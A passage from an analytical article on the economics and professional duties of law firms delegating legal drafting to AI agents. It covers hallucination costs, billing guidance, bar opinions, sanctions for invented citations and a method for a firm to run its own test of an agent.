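For a single assignment, the agent's price is small compared with the cost of four hours of review. At $400 an hour, an agent that costs $10 more pays for itself if its draft saves the reviewer 90 seconds. The choice of model should therefore depend on which model's drafts are quickest to check and repair. On Artificial Analysis's leaderboard, Muse Spark 1.3 costs $3.43 per task and GPT-6.2 Astra costs $6.35, but Muse Spark averages 1.68 material hallucinations and Astra 0.06. If each hallucination takes ten minutes to trace, Muse Spark saves $2.92 in price but adds $108 of a lawyer's time. However, Muse Spark misses about 2.2 criteria on a 55-criterion task, while Astra misses 3.4, so a firm more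 worried about omissions than hallucinations could reasonably prefer Muse Spark.

Whether the firm gains from the saved hours depends on how it charges. The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) requires hourly bills to reflect the time lawyers actually spent. In the example, delegation would therefore cut an hourly client's bill by about $1,520. Under a fixed fee, the firm would keep that saving. A panel described by ILTA (2026) defined the return on AI as fixed-fee revenue minus the cost of labour and AI, and warned that these calculations won't change behaviour while firms reward lawyers for billing 2,500 hours a year.

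California's guidance also treats a general AI subscription as overhead, like a library. A firm may pass on an AI fee incurred for a specific client's matter if the fee agreement discloses it, but needs the client's informed written consent to add a markup.

### Duties that no score removes

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies lawyers' existing duties to generative AI. These duties include competence, confidentiality, communication with clients, supervision and reasonable fees. The Alabama State Bar's opinion likewise holds that AI creates no new duties and that lawyers remain fully responsible for the work, whatever the size of their firm.

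California's 2026 guidance, which the state's supreme court requested, goes further on agents. Under the guidance, a competent lawyer must keep control of strategy as well as remove false citations. She must understand how far an agent can act without a prompt and which data it can reach, and supervise it more closely the more freedom it has. She must reassess it periodically, since vendors update their systems, and again before using it for a new kind of task. A good result on contract review therefore does not settle whether the firm may use the same agent for a court brief.

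To protect confidentiality, lawyers must restrict an agent's access to the firm's email and document system, because the agent could carry information from one client's matter into another's. They must also prevent it from sending client information outside the firm without safeguards and human review.

The duty of candour forbids lawyers to mislead a court. Under the California guidance, a lawyer must review and approve every document before it reaches the court, and an agent must not file documents or communicate with the court on the lawyer's behalf. NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026) describes an Oregon opinion that allows lawyers to use agents to talk to prospective clients, with qualifications that include understanding how the tool works.

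These duties set a minimum for review in the delegation model. If an agent passed 99% of LAB's tasks, the repair term would be close to zero, but a lawyer would still have to review what the agent wrote.

#### Sanctions for invented citations

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods. It held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*), up from about 712 eleven months earlier (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*). Most cases involve people without a lawyer, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Vaquill AI, a vendor, analysed the same database and counted 14 US decisions involving a lawyer in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 by 10 October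 2026 (*AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker*, 2026). In the UK, the barrister Matthew Lee had recorded 100 suspected and confirmed cases by late October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

The problem may have peaked, but the recent counts are probably incomplete. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth, and he credits better models and tools for most of the decline. His database now has 944 cases from before 2026, about 230 more than it held in late December 2025, so he evidently found many of them late. The same may happen with this autumn's cases.

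Penalties vary widely. ComplexDiscovery (2026) reports $109,700 in sanctions and costs against one Oregon lawyer, and a $30,000 fine from the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a judge in a New York case imposed sanctions that ended the case and ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the problem. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge in Massachusetts barred a lawyer from representing his clients and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 in costs. At $1,520 saved per assignment, the $39,000 order would cancel the savings from about 26 assignments, and a client whose case has ended loses far more.

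LAB scores are a poor guide to this risk because the hallucination check does not cover statements about the law. Some courts now require citation checks before filing. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a change to one state's court rules that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate.

Software can do part of that work. Free Law Project, the non-profit organisation behind CourtListener, offers a free tool that finds the case a citation points to. A commercial citator, which tracks how later courts have treated a decision, can flag one that a higher court has overturned. Checking whether a real case supports the point it is cited for still takes a careful reading. Hicks also describes mistakes that only a lawyer who knows the case can catch. In Harvey's tests of AI-written briefs, even the strongest models sometimes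 conceded points that the client did not need to give up, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings.

### Firms buy products, but most leaderboards test models

A law firm usually buys a product that combines one or more models with instructions, legal databases and access to the firm's files. Vals AI and Artificial Analysis run models in test harnesses, so neither score measures how well that product performs.

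On Artificial Analysis' board, OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2 costs $7.33 per task and the general model GPT-6.2 Astra costs $6.35, both at maximum effort. The legal model scores 5.8 points higher. If that lead is not due to chance, using the legal model in the example above would save an average of ten minutes of repair per assignment, worth about $70, for an extra 98 cents.

The case against buying a legal product is that general models are improving so quickly that a firm may soon need nothing on top of them. In *Harvey's strategic evolution*, an essay from the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, Anthea Roberts and David Wilkins call this a serious argument and leave the question open. In favor of buying, they describe Harvey's early investment in security, administrative controls and the separation of client matters. Benchmarks do not score these features, although data security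 was the most common worry in 8am's survey.

Firms also find it hard to learn how well a product works before they buy it. Roberts and Wilkins had not tried Harvey, and point out that nobody can sign up to test it for $20 a month. Allen & Overy, now A&O Shearman, had an unusual advantage as Harvey's first customer, because it let the company experiment inside the firm before giving the product to 3,500 lawyers.

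Legora, one of Harvey's main competitors, argues that tests should cover the whole setup, because that is what a legal team uses. It selects its benchmark from 5,161 cases, each reviewed by a legal professional. The argument is sound, but Legora is testing its own product. The law firm Allens left Harvey, CoCounsel and Lexis+ AI out of its 2025 report, although it benchmarks several such products itself. Law firms therefore probably have some of the most useful comparisons but haven't published them.

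A connection to a legal database doesn't make a product safe. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found that legal research systems connected this way still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Those products have changed since, so a firm has reason to test the current version.

### How a firm could run its own test

A firm can measure most of the inputs to the delegation model, one kind of assignment at a time. For example, it might test the agent on 20 closed matters in which an associate wrote a change-of-control report. Closed matters have an advantage over invented ones because the firm knows what happened next, including any problem found after the deal. A few of the matters should contain no problems, to show whether the agent raises false alarms.

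The duty of confidentiality continues after a matter closes, so the firm must first either establish that the product protects the files or get the clients' informed consent. It should also remove the associate's finished report from anything the agent can search, because a product connected to the firm's document system might otherwise find it. Deals that the press covered in detail are a poor choice because the model may have been trained on that coverage.

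The firm then gives the agent the partner's original request, unedited, in the product and at the settings it would use in practice. The agent should attempt each assignment three times, as Allens does with its questions. One draft goes to a reviewer who did not work on the matter. She reviews and repairs it as she would a colleague's draft, and records how many minutes she spends on reviewing and on repairing. A second lawyer, who knows the matter, compares the corrected report with the one in the file, without being told which is which, and lists the errors that remain in each. This comparison gives the firm its own human baseline and the two chances that the loss term requires.

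Reviewers should sort errors by what they could do to the client, not by number.

| Severity | Example in a Crestview report | Consequence for delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Overlooks the Pinnacle licence | Count how many survive review |
| Serious | Gives the wrong total exposure | Add a specific check to the review |
| Minor | Rates a risk "medium" when it is "high" | Include the repair time |
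| Style | Takes 60 pages to describe nine issues | Include the editing time |

The agent's other two drafts need only a half-hour look at the main findings, to show whether its results are consistent.

With the figures used earlier, the 20 full reviews take 80 hours and the repairs about 44. The second lawyer's hour per matter adds 20 hours, and the quick looks add 20 more. The total is about 164 hours, or $66,000 at the assumed rate, while 60 agent runs at Argon's price cost $633. At 3.8 hours saved per assignment, the firm recovers those hours after about 43 assignments. The test therefore makes much more sense for work the firm does every week than for work it does twice a year.

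Twenty matters are enough to estimate review and repair times, but not to rule out rare critical errors. If none of the 20 corrected reports contained a critical error, the true rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that it is below 0.8%, the rate above which delegation was no longer worthwhile in the Crestview example, the firm would need nearly 400 reports without one. It could start with low-stakes assignments and have a second lawyer check a sample of finished reports each month. After the vendor changes the model, rerunning the original 20 matters would show whether the old figures still hold.
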